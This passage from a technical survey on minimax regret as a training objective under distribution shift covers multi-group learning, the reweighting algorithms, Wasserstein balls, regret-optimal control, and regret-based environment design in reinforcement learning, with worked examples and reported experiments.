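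In the earlier example, where $y=x$ in one group and $y=-x$ in the other, the center is a slope of 0. If $x$ has a variance of 1, the floor is also 1, which is the entire variance of the outcome. The guarantee is then no better than the one for a policy that ignores $x$ and always predicts the average.

A simulation by Freni and colleagues uses three environments in which one input relates differently to the outcome, but the noise variance is always 0.25. Because the noise is equal, minimizing worst-case error and minimizing worst-case regret lead to the same policy, and subtracting 0.25 from the errors gives the regrets. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 16.33. A random forest trained on 1,000 cases to minimize worst-case error reached about 16.50, compared with 24.63 for an ordinary forest. More data could therefore reduce the first forest's worst-case regret by only about 1%.

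The robust forest's average squared error over all cases was also higher (13.65 against 12.82). The policy could get well below 16.33 only if it had information about which environment a case came from, or if the family were smaller.

### Data from known groups

Agarwal and Zhang's learner needs to know the weights, which is often unrealistic. But hospitals frequently have labeled cases from several known groups. Mo and colleagues apply MRO directly to these groups. They estimate each group's best achievable risk as the lowest average loss that any policy achieves on that group's cases.

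With $K$ groups, the worst-case regret of this policy typically exceeds the floor by at most an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{v+\ln K}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $v$ measures the richness of the class and $n_{\min}$ is the number of cases in the smallest group. A single small hospital can therefore weaken the guarantee for all of them. Like any limit on worst-case regret, the guarantee also covers every mixture of the groups.

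Mo and colleagues extend it to groups that the learner has never seen. They treat the observed groups as random draws from a larger population of groups, such as all hospitals in a country. The worst of the observed hospitals is usually less extreme than the worst that exists, so the bound needs an extra term, of order

$$\left(\frac{v\ln(K/v)}{K}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is large when groups close to the worst case are rare. For linear regression, $\alpha$ is at least the number of coefficients if the groups' coefficients vary smoothly in every direction. With five coefficients and $\alpha=5$, the extra term is about 0.7 for 100 groups and 0.3 for 10,000, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that a guarantee for unseen groups is possible in principle, but the guarantee is likely to be too weak to use with a realistic number of hospitals.

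Their simulations are more encouraging. In the main comparisons, they trained linear models with five coefficients on 100 groups and tested them on 10,000 new groups from the same population. They compared MRO with ERM on the pooled data, DRO over the groups, and the method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, which uses a zero baseline. Each of the other methods had a weakness:

| Change in the simulation | Method whose worst-case regret rose |
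|---|---|
| One type of group became rarer in training | ERM on pooled data |
| Noise varied more between groups | DRO |
| The same amount was added to every group's coefficients | Zero baseline |

MRO was stable under all three changes and had the lowest worst-case regret overall. It also improved as the number of training groups rose from 25 to 400. The ranking is unsurprising because MRO minimizes worst-case regret, but the result shows that the policy can work on new groups even when the theoretical bound is weak.

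Mo and colleagues then used data on 41,799 US kidney transplants that eventually failed, from 100 centers with 210 to 1,255 patients each. The task was to predict the time from the transplant to the patient's death or the kidney's failure. They held out 100 patients per center for testing and repeated the analysis 30 times. On the original data, all four methods had similar worst-case regret, and ERM on the pooled data did slightly better than the rest.

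The methods differed only when the data from one center were altered, chosen because its outcomes were the hardest to predict. The changes either added noise with a variance of up to 1 to the center's outcomes (after a transformation that makes the times less skewed) or raised the effect of every input by up to 0.4. More noise hurt DRO most, and larger changes in the effects hurt pooled ERM and the zero-baseline method. MRO roughly matched or beat the best of the other methods in every test. The experiment supports MRO if a hospital system expects changes like these, but it does not show that the actual differences between the 100 centers were large enough to need a robust method.

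### Groups that are not mixtures of the training groups

Freni and colleagues prove a guarantee for some new groups that are not mixtures of the old ones. It requires the inputs to have the same distribution everywhere. Let $f^*_k(x)$ be the mean outcome for input $x$ in training group $k$, and suppose that the mean outcome in a new group $P$ is a weighted average of these, $\sum_k q_kf^*_k(x)$. If the class contains all such averages, then for squared error

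$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_k q_kf^*_k(x)-f(x)\Big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \sum_k q_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*_k(x)-f(x))^2\big]\ \le\ \max_k\mathrm{Regret}_{P_k}(f).$$

The first inequality holds because squaring is a convex function, so the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

For example, suppose the outcome is always 0 at one hospital and always 1 at another. A third hospital where the outcome is always 0.5 is not a mixture of the two, since a mixture would contain only zeros and ones. Guessing 0.5 has a regret of 0.25 at each of the first two hospitals, so the guarantee limits its regret at the third to 0.25, although its actual regret there is zero.

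The same guarantee can fail for squared error itself. If outcomes at the third hospital vary around 0.5 with a variance of 4, guessing 0.5 has a squared error of 4 there, compared with 0.25 at the other two, though its regret is still zero. The guarantee covers squared error only if the noise variance is the same in every group, because the training groups give no information about how noisy a new one will be. For the same reason, a hospital cannot tell from the regret guarantee how accurate the predictions will be for its own patients.

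The requirement that inputs have the same distribution is also strong. A policy may have low average regret in the training groups but do badly on a rare kind of patient, and a new hospital may treat mostly such patients.

In simulations where both the inputs and the relations differed between groups, Freni and colleagues' regret-trained forest had lower worst-case regret on new cases from the same groups than an ordinary forest and two other robust methods. Their test on Californian house prices was harder because it held out entire counties. The forest trained for worst-case regret had a lower worst-case *error* than an ordinary forest in only one of the five held-out areas (0.40 against 0.53). In the other four, its worst-case error was between 0.04 and 0.18 higher.

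The forest trained for worst-case error beat the ordinary forest in four of the five areas and in 126 of 200 tests with randomly chosen counties. Neither guarantee necessarily applies to these counties, because they have different inputs and are probably not mixtures of the others.

### Competing with the best policy for each group

When the inputs show which group a person belongs to, a policy can treat the groups differently, and the floor may disappear. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, study this situation. They consider a single distribution $P$ and a collection $\mathcal G$ of groups, such as women, smokers and people over 60. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of cases in group $g$. Their aim is one policy $f$ with

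$$R_{P_g}(f)\ \le\ \min_{h\in F}R_{P_g}(h)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }g\in\mathcal G.$$

This is a uniform regret bound with no floor, since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the data allow. It is possible because $f$ need not belong to $F$, which serves only as the comparator. For example, the misspecified class for the invented hospital contains only "flag everyone", which is best for profile A, and "flag no one", which is best for profile B. A policy that flags only profile A patients is outside the class but matches the better of these two policies on each profile. It therefore has no positive regret against the class on any mixture of the profiles, even when an input shift changes which of the two original policies is better.

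Combining policies is this simple only when the groups don't overlap. A woman over 60 who smokes belongs to three groups, and the best policy for each may recommend something different. If the loss is an average over individual cases, a suitable $f$ still exists, because the policy that makes the best decision for every input does at least as well in every group as any member of $F$. But that policy is hard to approximate closely enough with limited data. For finite collections of groups and policies, Rothblum and Yona give a method whose required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of each.

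For other losses, a suitable policy may not exist. Suppose the loss is the average of the false positive rate (the share of healthy people flagged) and the false negative rate (the share of sick people missed). The best policy for a group then flags people whose risk of disease is above the group's average. A person with a 20% risk should be flagged in a group with an average risk of 10%, but not in one with an average of 30%. If the person belongs to both groups, no decision is right for both. A suitable policy can still exist for some losses that are not averages over cases. Rothblum and Yona point out that calibration, which requires events given a probability of 80% to happen about 80% of the time, can hold in many overlapping groups at once.

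*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) refines the guarantee by replacing $\varepsilon$ with an amount that depends on the group, so that a small group need not weaken the guarantee for a large one. Scaled MRO has a similar purpose, but achieving it raises regret on distant targets when no single policy in the class suits them all. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) points out that assuming one policy in the class is nearly best for every group would exclude cases where the groups need very different policies. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) focuses on problems in which, for each group, some policy in the class makes no errors. The best achievable risk is then zero in every group, so regret equals absolute loss.

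All of these groups come from one distribution, so the relation between inputs and outcomes is fixed. The model covers a relation shift between two hospitals only if the hospital is one of the inputs, and it does not cover a hospital that opens later. The guarantee also depends on who chooses the groups and the policy class. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to discriminate against a group could delete the inputs that identify it, or choose a class that contains only policies that are bad for it. The learned policy could then satisfy the bound and still serve that group badly.

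## Training for low worst-case regret

MRO contains one optimization inside another, because the learner has to minimize the highest of several regrets, and each regret depends on the best policy for its own distribution. For a family of $K$ distributions, Agarwal and Zhang reduce this to a series of ordinary ERM fits. The learner first fits the best policy for each distribution and records its average loss, $\hat R^*_{P_k}$. It then gives every distribution the same weight, $q_{1,k}=1/K$, and repeats two steps:

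$$f_t=\arg\min_{f\in F}\sum_k q_{t,k}\,\hat R_{P_k}(f),\qquad q_{t+1,k}\ \propto\ q_{t,k}\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\hat R_{P_k}(f_t)-\hat R^*_{P_k}]\big).$$

The first step fits one policy to the weighted mixture. The second raises the weights of the distributions on which that policy has high regret, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change.

The same loop performs DRO if every $\hat R^*_{P_k}$ is set to zero, so MRO requires only $K$ more fits than DRO, all at the start. Those fits need to be good, because if training stops too early on one distribution, its $\hat R^*_{P_k}$ is too high, its estimated regret is too low, and it gets too little weight.

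### Two rounds by hand

Take the guessing example again, with any guess allowed, and add a third distribution under which the number is always 0. The best guesses are then 0.1 for $P_1$, 0.5 for $P_2$ and 0 for $P_3$, and the regret of a guess is its squared distance from the best one. The best guess for a mixture is the weighted average of the three. With $\eta=20$, the first two rounds are:

| Round | Weights ($P_1$, $P_2$, $P_3$) | Guess | Regret ($P_1$, $P_2$, $P_3$) |
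|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.13, 0.64, 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.11 |

After round 1, the weights are multiplied by $e^{0.2}$, $e^{1.8}$ and $e^{0.8}$ and rescaled. Most of the weight moves to $P_2$, and the second guess overshoots, so its worst-case regret is higher than that of the first guess. The third guess would overshoot in the other direction, to 0.17. But the average of the first two guesses, 0.27, has a worst-case regret of 0.07, close to the minimum of 0.0625, which occurs at a guess of 0.25.

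The guarantee is therefore for the average over rounds, not for the last policy. Let $B$ be the largest weight that any target gives to a training case, as in the previous section. After $T$ rounds with $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/(B^2T)}$,

$$\max_k\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[\hat R_{P_k}(f_t)-\hat R^*_{P_k}\big]\ \le\ \min_{f\in F}\max_k\big[\hat R_{P_k}(f)-\hat R^*_{P_k}\big]+2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}}.$$

(The printed proposition leaves out the first term on the right, but the proof includes it.) The left side is the worst-case regret of a policy that picks one of the $T$ fitted policies at random for each case. With squared error, averaging their predictions does at least as well.

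Under the bound, getting within 0.01 of the minimum with $B=4.5$ and ten distributions takes up to 1.9 million rounds, each with a refit. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $T=n^2$ rounds, or 44 million for Chi-Mei's 6,637 training patients, so that the optimization error is no larger than the sampling error. That many rounds are needed only to match the fast rate for squared error, and about $n$ rounds match the slower rate. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $K$, but each round evaluates the policy on all $K$ distributions, so the total computation is roughly proportional to $K$.

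Agarwal and Zhang also state that the MRO policy is always the ERM policy for some mixture of the distributions. In the guessing example, that mixture is half $P_2$ and half $P_3$. $P_1$ gets no weight because its regret is below the maximum. If this held generally, regret training would amount to finding the right proportions for the training data.

It holds when policies can be averaged or randomized, but can fail otherwise. In the earlier example where DRO chose better, the class had three policies and MRO chose $f_2$, with a worst-case regret of 0.50. No mixture of the two distributions makes $f_2$ the best policy, so the algorithm would instead alternate between $f_1$ and $f_3$. Using $f_1$ for a random 46% of cases and $f_3$ for the rest gives a worst-case regret of about 0.28, much lower than any single policy in the class.

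### A faster method for smooth losses

Refitting a policy in every round is wasteful if the weights have barely changed. Mo and colleagues instead take one small step per round. At the current parameters $\theta$, they compute each group's regret $r_k$ and the gradient $g_k$ of its average loss, then choose weights $\gamma_k$ that sum to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_k\gamma_k r_k-\frac{1}{2L}\Big\|\sum_k\gamma_k g_k\Big\|^2.$$

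The parameters then move by $-\frac1L\sum_k\gamma_k g_k$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. Following only the worst group's gradient works less well because the worst-case regret has a kink wherever two groups tie for the highest regret. The solution is usually at such a kink, and the steps zigzag across it.

If the curvature is also at least $\mu>0$ in every direction, each step multiplies the upper bound on the squared distance from the solution by $(L-\mu)/(L+\mu)$. With $L=10\mu$, 100 steps reduce this bound by a factor of about 500 million. In the guessing example, the curvature is the same everywhere, so $L=\mu$ and a single step from 0.20 reaches 0.25 exactly. For losses that are convex but flat in some directions, Mo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large coefficients. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex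 in the parameters.

### A ball of distributions around the data

The possible target distributions often can't be listed, so one alternative is to allow every distribution in which no case is more than $B$ times as common as in training. For a fixed comparator $g$, the worst case is easy to compute as the average of $\ell(z,f)-\ell(z,g)$ over the fraction $1/B$ of cases where $f$ does worst relative to $g$. The worst-case regret is the highest such average over all comparators. Agarwal and Zhang note that this calculation requires a family of distributions that can reweight outcomes as well as inputs, so it does not apply to pure input shifts.

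Reweighting also cannot produce a case that never occurred in training. A Wasserstein ball can, because it contains the distributions that result from moving the training cases a limited distance. The *Wasserstein distance* of order $p$ between $P$ and $Q$ is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing cases $z$ from $P$ with cases $z'$ from $Q$. Order 2 gives the root-mean-square distance from the newsvendor example, and order 1 gives the plain average distance. Higher orders penalize long moves more. Moving 1% of the cases by 10 units gives a distance of 0.1 for order 1 and 1 for order 2.

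Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that ERM often minimizes worst-case regret over such a ball. To see why, suppose a factory chooses its output $\theta$ before knowing the price, and production costs $\theta^2/2$. Past prices average 10, so ERM maximizes $10\theta-\theta^2/2$, which gives an output of 10. In a ball of radius 1 and order 2, the average price can be anywhere from 9 to 11. DRO maximizes profit at the lowest average price, 9, which gives an output of 9.

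At an average price of $m$, the best output is $m$ and the regret of producing $\theta$ is $(\theta-m)^2/2$. The ERM output has a regret of 0.5 at either extreme, while the DRO output has a regret of 0 at a price of 9 and 2 at a price of 11. No other output has a lower worst-case regret than 10. To see why, let the output be $10+a$ and average its regrets at prices of $10+z$ and $10-z$:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(a-z)^2+\tfrac12(a+z)^2\Big]=\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12z^2.$$

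Any nonzero $a$ raises this average, and therefore the higher of the two regrets. For every shift in the average price, the ball also contains the opposite shift, so the best output is at the center.

The same argument works at every radius and for any loss that is jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity and strictly convex in the decision, provided that both are unconstrained. The Wasserstein order must be at least 2 so that the expected loss is finite throughout the ball.

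Other smooth losses are approximately quadratic near a unique ERM optimum, so opposite shifts nearly cancel there too. Regret training therefore departs from ERM by less than first order in the radius $\delta$. DRO typically departs at first order because one direction of shift usually raises the loss and the opposite direction lowers it, so protecting against the worst loss moves the policy in one direction. The factory's DRO output, for example, falls by 1 for every unit of radius.

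### When ERM leaves a choice

The argument for ERM changes if several policies fit the training data equally well, because their worst-case regret can then differ to first order in the size of the shift. Among these policies, regret training selects the one whose loss responds to small shifts most similarly to the losses of the others.

If one blood test in a linear regression reads exactly 0 for every training patient, its coefficient has no effect on the training loss, so ERM can't determine it. When coefficients are limited in size, regret training sets this one to 0, the middle of its possible range. That is a sensible default because the right coefficient for a patient with a nonzero reading could be positive or negative.

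Regret over a ball becomes almost useless here if coefficients have no limit. Suppose the blood test starts to read 0.001 times each patient's prediction error. The shift is tiny, but a policy with a coefficient of 1,000 on the test can now predict every outcome perfectly. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that as the radius shrinks toward zero, the lowest achievable worst-case regret approaches the average squared training error, even though it is zero when the radius is zero. The comparator is therefore meaningful only if the policy class excludes policies with such large coefficients.

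Even with limited coefficients, the preference for the middle disappears to first order if the tied regressions fit every training outcome exactly, because the first-order term is proportional to the size of the training errors. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect small-radius regret training to help a linear model with enough coefficients to fit its data perfectly.

These results show that ERM is enough when the loss is smooth, the optimum is unique, and the shift is small and in an unknown direction. Regret training is more likely to help if the loss has kinks, as in the newsvendor problem, or if the radius is large. It can also help when there is a list of known targets, since these need not be symmetric around the pooled data. In the three-distribution example above, equal pooling gives a guess of 0.20 instead of 0.25, even though the loss is quadratic.

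### The cost of computing regret over a ball

MRO is also harder to compute in the settings where it differs from ERM. For the piecewise-linear losses in Fiechtner and Blanchet's hardness result, even evaluating one policy's worst-case regret is NP-hard, while DRO stays tractable. Finding the worst shift for a fixed comparator is tractable too. Searching over comparators is hard because different shifts favor different comparators, and the search can have many separate peaks. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a regret calculation. A solution to the puzzle labels each statement true or false so that exactly one in each group of three is true, and deciding whether the regret reaches 2/3 amounts to deciding whether a solution exists. The newsvendor problem avoids this difficulty because it has only two peaks to check, one among smaller orders and one among larger orders.

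For harder problems, Fiechtner and Blanchet propose a *convex relaxation*, an easier problem whose solution is an upper bound on the regret. In the exact calculation, the worst-case shift may split each training case into parts and move them differently, but the comparator must use the same policy for all of them. The relaxation lets the comparator use a different policy for each part, as long as these policies have the same average for every case. This comparator is stronger than the ex-ante one but no stronger than the ex-post one. The relaxation also finds the policy in a single convex optimization.

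The relaxation overstates regret by at most $2L_\xi\delta$, where $L_\xi$ is the steepest slope of the loss in the uncertain quantity. For newspapers that sell for 2, this allows an error of 40 at a radius of 10, far more than the actual minimum regret of about 3. The measured accuracy is much better:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Newspapers bought at 0.1 | Order almost identical to the exact one up to a radius of about 6 |
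| Newspapers bought at 1.5 | Orders indistinguishable at every radius tested |
| Two products with linked demand, 100 observations | Regret almost identical to the exact minimum |

In another newsvendor test, the relaxation took about 0.1 seconds, while an earlier relaxation by Cho and Yang sometimes took more than 90 seconds. The earlier method gave slightly tighter upper bounds, but neither method consistently found the better order. All of these problems have only one or two decisions, so the tests provide little evidence about accuracy for models with many parameters.

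Fiechtner and Blanchet also apply regret to investing. Suppose a risky asset's cost per unit invested, adjusted for risk, could be anywhere from −3 (a gain) to 1 (a loss). DRO invests nothing. Investing 75% minimizes the worst-case regret, which is 0.75 at both extremes. In their experiment with one risky asset, DRO likewise invested nothing once the radius passed a threshold, while the regret-minimizing investor still held some of the asset.

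But as the radius grows further, the regret-minimizing investor goes back to putting everything in the risky asset. Losses cannot exceed 100% and gains have no limit, so with little information left, the largest possible regret comes from missing a gain. Few people would invest their savings by this rule, and it supports the complaint that motivated adversarial regret, which is that ordinary regret can reward optimism.

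### Controllers that can learn

A controller acts repeatedly on a system, such as a vehicle or a stock of goods, that is subject to random disturbances. In the standard linear-quadratic model, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and the disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. The standard controller, designed for the estimated distribution, does not in general minimize regret over many steps, even though ERM does so for quadratic losses in a single decision.

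Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, minimize worst-case ex-post regret. The disturbances may have any distribution whose mean and covariance are close to given estimates, and may be correlated across time. They search for the best *affine* controller, whose actions are linear functions of past disturbances plus a constant.

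Opposite errors in the mean again balance, so the constant part of the controller is fixed at the estimated mean. Al Taha and Bitar choose the response to past disturbances by minimizing the expected regret under the estimates plus two penalties, which limit the regret from errors in the mean and the covariance respectively. The problem is convex, and in their experiments the resulting controllers could outperform other data-driven designs when the sample was small. However, part of the regret they minimize comes from lacking foresight, which no real controller can avoid.

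Fiechtner and Blanchet's 2026 paper on control uses ex-ante regret instead, and its controller can learn because every disturbance comes from the same unknown distribution. With known mean $\mu$, the ideal action at step $t$ is $K_tx_t+H_t\mu$, where $x_t$ is the state and $K_t$ and $H_t$ are known matrices. The regret-minimizing affine controller uses

$$u_t=K_tx_t+H_t\hat\mu+\Lambda_t(\bar w_t-\hat\mu),$$

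where $\hat\mu$ is the original estimate of the mean and $\bar w_t$ is the average disturbance so far. The standard controller has $\Lambda_t=0$ and never updates its estimate. Setting $\Lambda_t=H_t$ would replace the estimate with the observed average, which is noisy in early steps.

The best $\Lambda_t$ is a compromise between the two. If disturbances are single numbers with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and the estimated mean could be wrong by up to $\delta$, then

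$$\Lambda_t=\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2/t}\,H_t.$$

With $\delta=0.10$ and $\sigma=0.12$, the controller makes 41% of the full correction after one observation and 87% after ten. With only one step, it has nothing to learn from, and the standard controller is optimal again. When the covariance is also uncertain, Fiechtner and Blanchet find the corrections by solving a convex program, which took well under a second for 20 steps and four assets.

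Their main experiment is the sale of a million shares, priced at $100 each, in 20 steps. The estimated price drift is zero, and trades themselves move the price. Costs are in millions of dollars and include a penalty for holding risky stock:

| Controller | Cost if the estimates are right | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| DRO | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.54 |
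| MRO | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

MRO reduces worst-case regret by $1.1 million compared with DRO but raises the worst-case cost by about $370,000. It also doubles the cost if the estimates are right, because the controller then reacts to random price moves as if they were a trend. The DRO and standard controllers don't react to price moves in this experiment because they follow fixed schedules.

The regret figures also depend on what the comparator is allowed to do. The DRO controller never costs more than $0.12 million, so a regret of $1.54 million means that the comparator makes a net gain of at least $1.4 million by trading on the price drift. The MRO controller partly does the same, selling shares it does not own when prices fall and buying more when they rise. For a fund that can trade freely, the comparator's gain is a missed opportunity. For a company that only wants to sell its shares,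 a comparator that cannot speculate would be more appropriate, and DRO's regret against it could be much smaller.

The corrections approached the ideal ones in the experiment, but Fiechtner and Blanchet have not yet proved that they do so in general. Their result also assumes that the distribution stays the same throughout. If the price drift reversed halfway through the sale, the average of past moves would point in the wrong direction.

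## Regret in reinforcement learning across environments

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts step by step, collects rewards and improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Developers can often change the simulator's settings, such as where a maze's walls are or how slippery a floor is. Researchers call each full combination of settings a *level*, written $\theta$. A level takes the place of a single target distribution, and a distribution shift is a change in how often each level occurs.

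This field works with rewards, so higher is better. The *return* of a policy $\pi$ on a level, and its regret there, are

$$V(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the loss is minus the return, this is the same regret as before.

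### Why worst-case return is a poor training target

The counterpart of DRO would train a policy on the levels where its return is lowest, but some levels are impossible. If a wall seals off the goal of a maze, every policy has a return of zero there, so the level is always among the worst, and a policy learns nothing from training on it. Regret on that level is also zero, because even the best policy fails, so a search for high-regret levels would not select it.

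Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two policies and two levels, the second of which nobody can solve:

| Policy | Return ($\theta_1$, $\theta_2$) | Worst return | Regret ($\theta_1$, $\theta_2$) | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0 | 100, 0 | 100 |
| B | 100, −1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

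The useless policy A ranks above B on worst-case return because B loses one point on the impossible level. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret avoids this mistake if some policy succeeds on every solvable level and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. Under these conditions, every policy that minimizes worst-case regret also succeeds on every solvable level. Maximizing average return does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, a policy that always succeeds averages 75, while five other policies each average 80 despite failing on at least one level.

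The problem also appears in practice. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained maze policies on the levels with the lowest return. In most runs, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of levels from their main random generator. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary mazes.

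### Environment design as a game

Dennis and colleagues call the task of choosing training levels automatically *unsupervised environment design*. They treat it as a game between the policy and a level-chooser, usually called the adversary. The simplest level-chooser ignores the policy and draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Training this way, called *domain randomization*, maximizes average return, much as ERM minimizes average loss. A level-chooser that minimizes return corresponds to Wald's rule, and one that maximizes regret corresponds to Savage's.

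In the regret version, the policy's gain is the level-chooser's loss. If they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. The game resembles the reweighting loop in the previous section, except that the level-chooser can also build new levels.

The best return on a new level is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the policy they care about, the protagonist. Each round of their method, PAIRED, has three steps:

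1. The level-chooser builds a level, and both agents attempt it several times.
2. The regret estimate is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
3. Training pushes the protagonist to reduce this number, and the antagonist and the level-chooser to increase it.

An impossible level has a regret score of zero because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, the levels with the highest regret are the easiest of those that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so difficulty rises as the protagonist improves.

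Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts at each:

| Training levels | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest return | 10% | 0% |
| Highest estimated regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

These are large improvements, but a policy that fails 82% of the time on a solvable maze is far from minimizing worst-case regret. The theorem assumes that the antagonist and the level-chooser jointly find their best response, but training several agents at once may not converge.

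Later methods often drop the learned level-chooser. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) generates random levels, scores each by estimated regret, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, note that such methods have generally done better than learned level-choosers. All of them depend on the quality of the regret estimate.

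### Estimating regret without the best policy

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the policy's average return with that of an antagonist, which serves as the reference policy, so it tends to understate regret. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the antagonist can also end up with no learning signal, which makes the estimate poor.

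Two other scores need no second agent. They use the *value estimate* $\hat V(o_t)$, a prediction of future return that many training methods already compute from the current observation $o_t$. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares it with $R_{\max}$, the highest return anyone has seen on the level:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-\hat V(o_t)\big).$$

*Positive value loss* (PVL) averages the occasions on which things went better than predicted:

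$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Big),\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(o_{t+1})-\hat V(o_t).$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at one step, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the regret estimates MaxMC and PVL on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels a trained policy never solved to ones it always solved. On solvable levels where only success counts, regret is roughly one minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises. MaxMC rose slightly instead, and PVL was so noisy that it often gave high priority to levels the policy had already mastered.

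Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimates, since the robot sees only its immediate surroundings. A simplified calculation supports this. Suppose success earns 1, there is no discounting, $\lambda=1$, and the initial value estimate is the same number $v$ on every level because the levels look alike. On a level with success rate $p$, the first term of PVL averages $p(1-v)$, which rises with $p$. The first term of MaxMC is $1-v$ on any level that has been solved and $-v$ on the others, so it also favors easier levels. If the value estimate were exactly right, $v=p$, PVL's first term would average $p(1-p)$, which still isn't regret because it is highest on levels the policy solves half the time.

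Rutherford and colleagues recommend scoring levels directly by $p(1-p)$, which they call *learnability*, and they measure the success rate $p$ by running the policy on each level. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, did better than PLR and ACCEL on the hardest solvable levels in their robot task. In two other maze environments, it was also more robust than the regret-based methods they tested. Scoring levels by $1-p$, which equals true regret on solvable levels, worked about as well as their method when they allowed only solvable levels. The same score did badly when they included unsolvable levels, because those have a success rate of zero and so get the highest score. The results are therefore evidence against the estimates of regret rather than against using regret as a target.

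Training on learnability gives no guarantee about worst-case regret. A level that the policy solves 10% of the time has a regret of about 0.9 but a learnability of only 0.09, the same as a level it solves 90% of the time. Training on learnability can still improve the policy faster, and recent work has moved in this direction. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that learnability is the variance of the return when the only outcomes are success and failure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of the evidence against the two regret scores. *PACE* (2026) argues that high-regret levels are often beyond the policy's current ability, and instead scores a level by how much a trial update on it changes the policy's parameters.

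Others have tried to repair the estimates. Mead and colleagues study mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only path, so the agent has to fetch a key first. MaxMC misses such levels until someone solves them, and PVL misses them because they tend to go worse than predicted, not better. Their alternative, *maximised negative advantage*, looks for the most promising point in a failed attempt. If the environment is deterministic and the values are exact, then

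$$G(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \max_t\big[\text{discounted rewards up to step }t+\gamma^tV(s_t)\big]-V(s_0),$$

because a better policy could repeat the same actions up to state $s_t$ and continue from there as the current policy would. For example, if the expected return is 0.2 at the start and 0.9 once the agent has the key, but the agent then gets stuck, regret is at least 0.7 without discounting. MaxMC would still give that level a score of zero or less if nobody had ever solved it.

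In practice, the values are estimates, and an overestimate can make an impossible level look promising. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the policy has never solved, which also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard. The new score improved every environment-design method they tried. It helped most when combined with a level-chooser that builds the maze as the agent explores it, especially in large mazes.

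*TRACED* (2025) estimates regret as positive value loss (PVL) plus a multiple of the error in predicting the next state, and proves a tighter bound on the estimate's error. However, the proof replaces one component of regret with an upper bound, so the correction can be too large when that bound is loose.

### When the policy cannot see the level

The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero if the policy can tell which level it is in, but it can be higher if some levels look the same.

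Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden at the left or right end. Reaching the goal earns 1, and going to the other end earns −1. The best worst-case strategy is to choose an end at random, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 on both versions. The environment also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret there is at most 0.9. A level-chooser that maximizes regret will eventually select only T-mazes, half of each version, although the policy has nothing left to learn from them. The policy may therefore never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, even though its worst-case regret is already as low as possible.

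Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. Their remedy is to solve a series of games:

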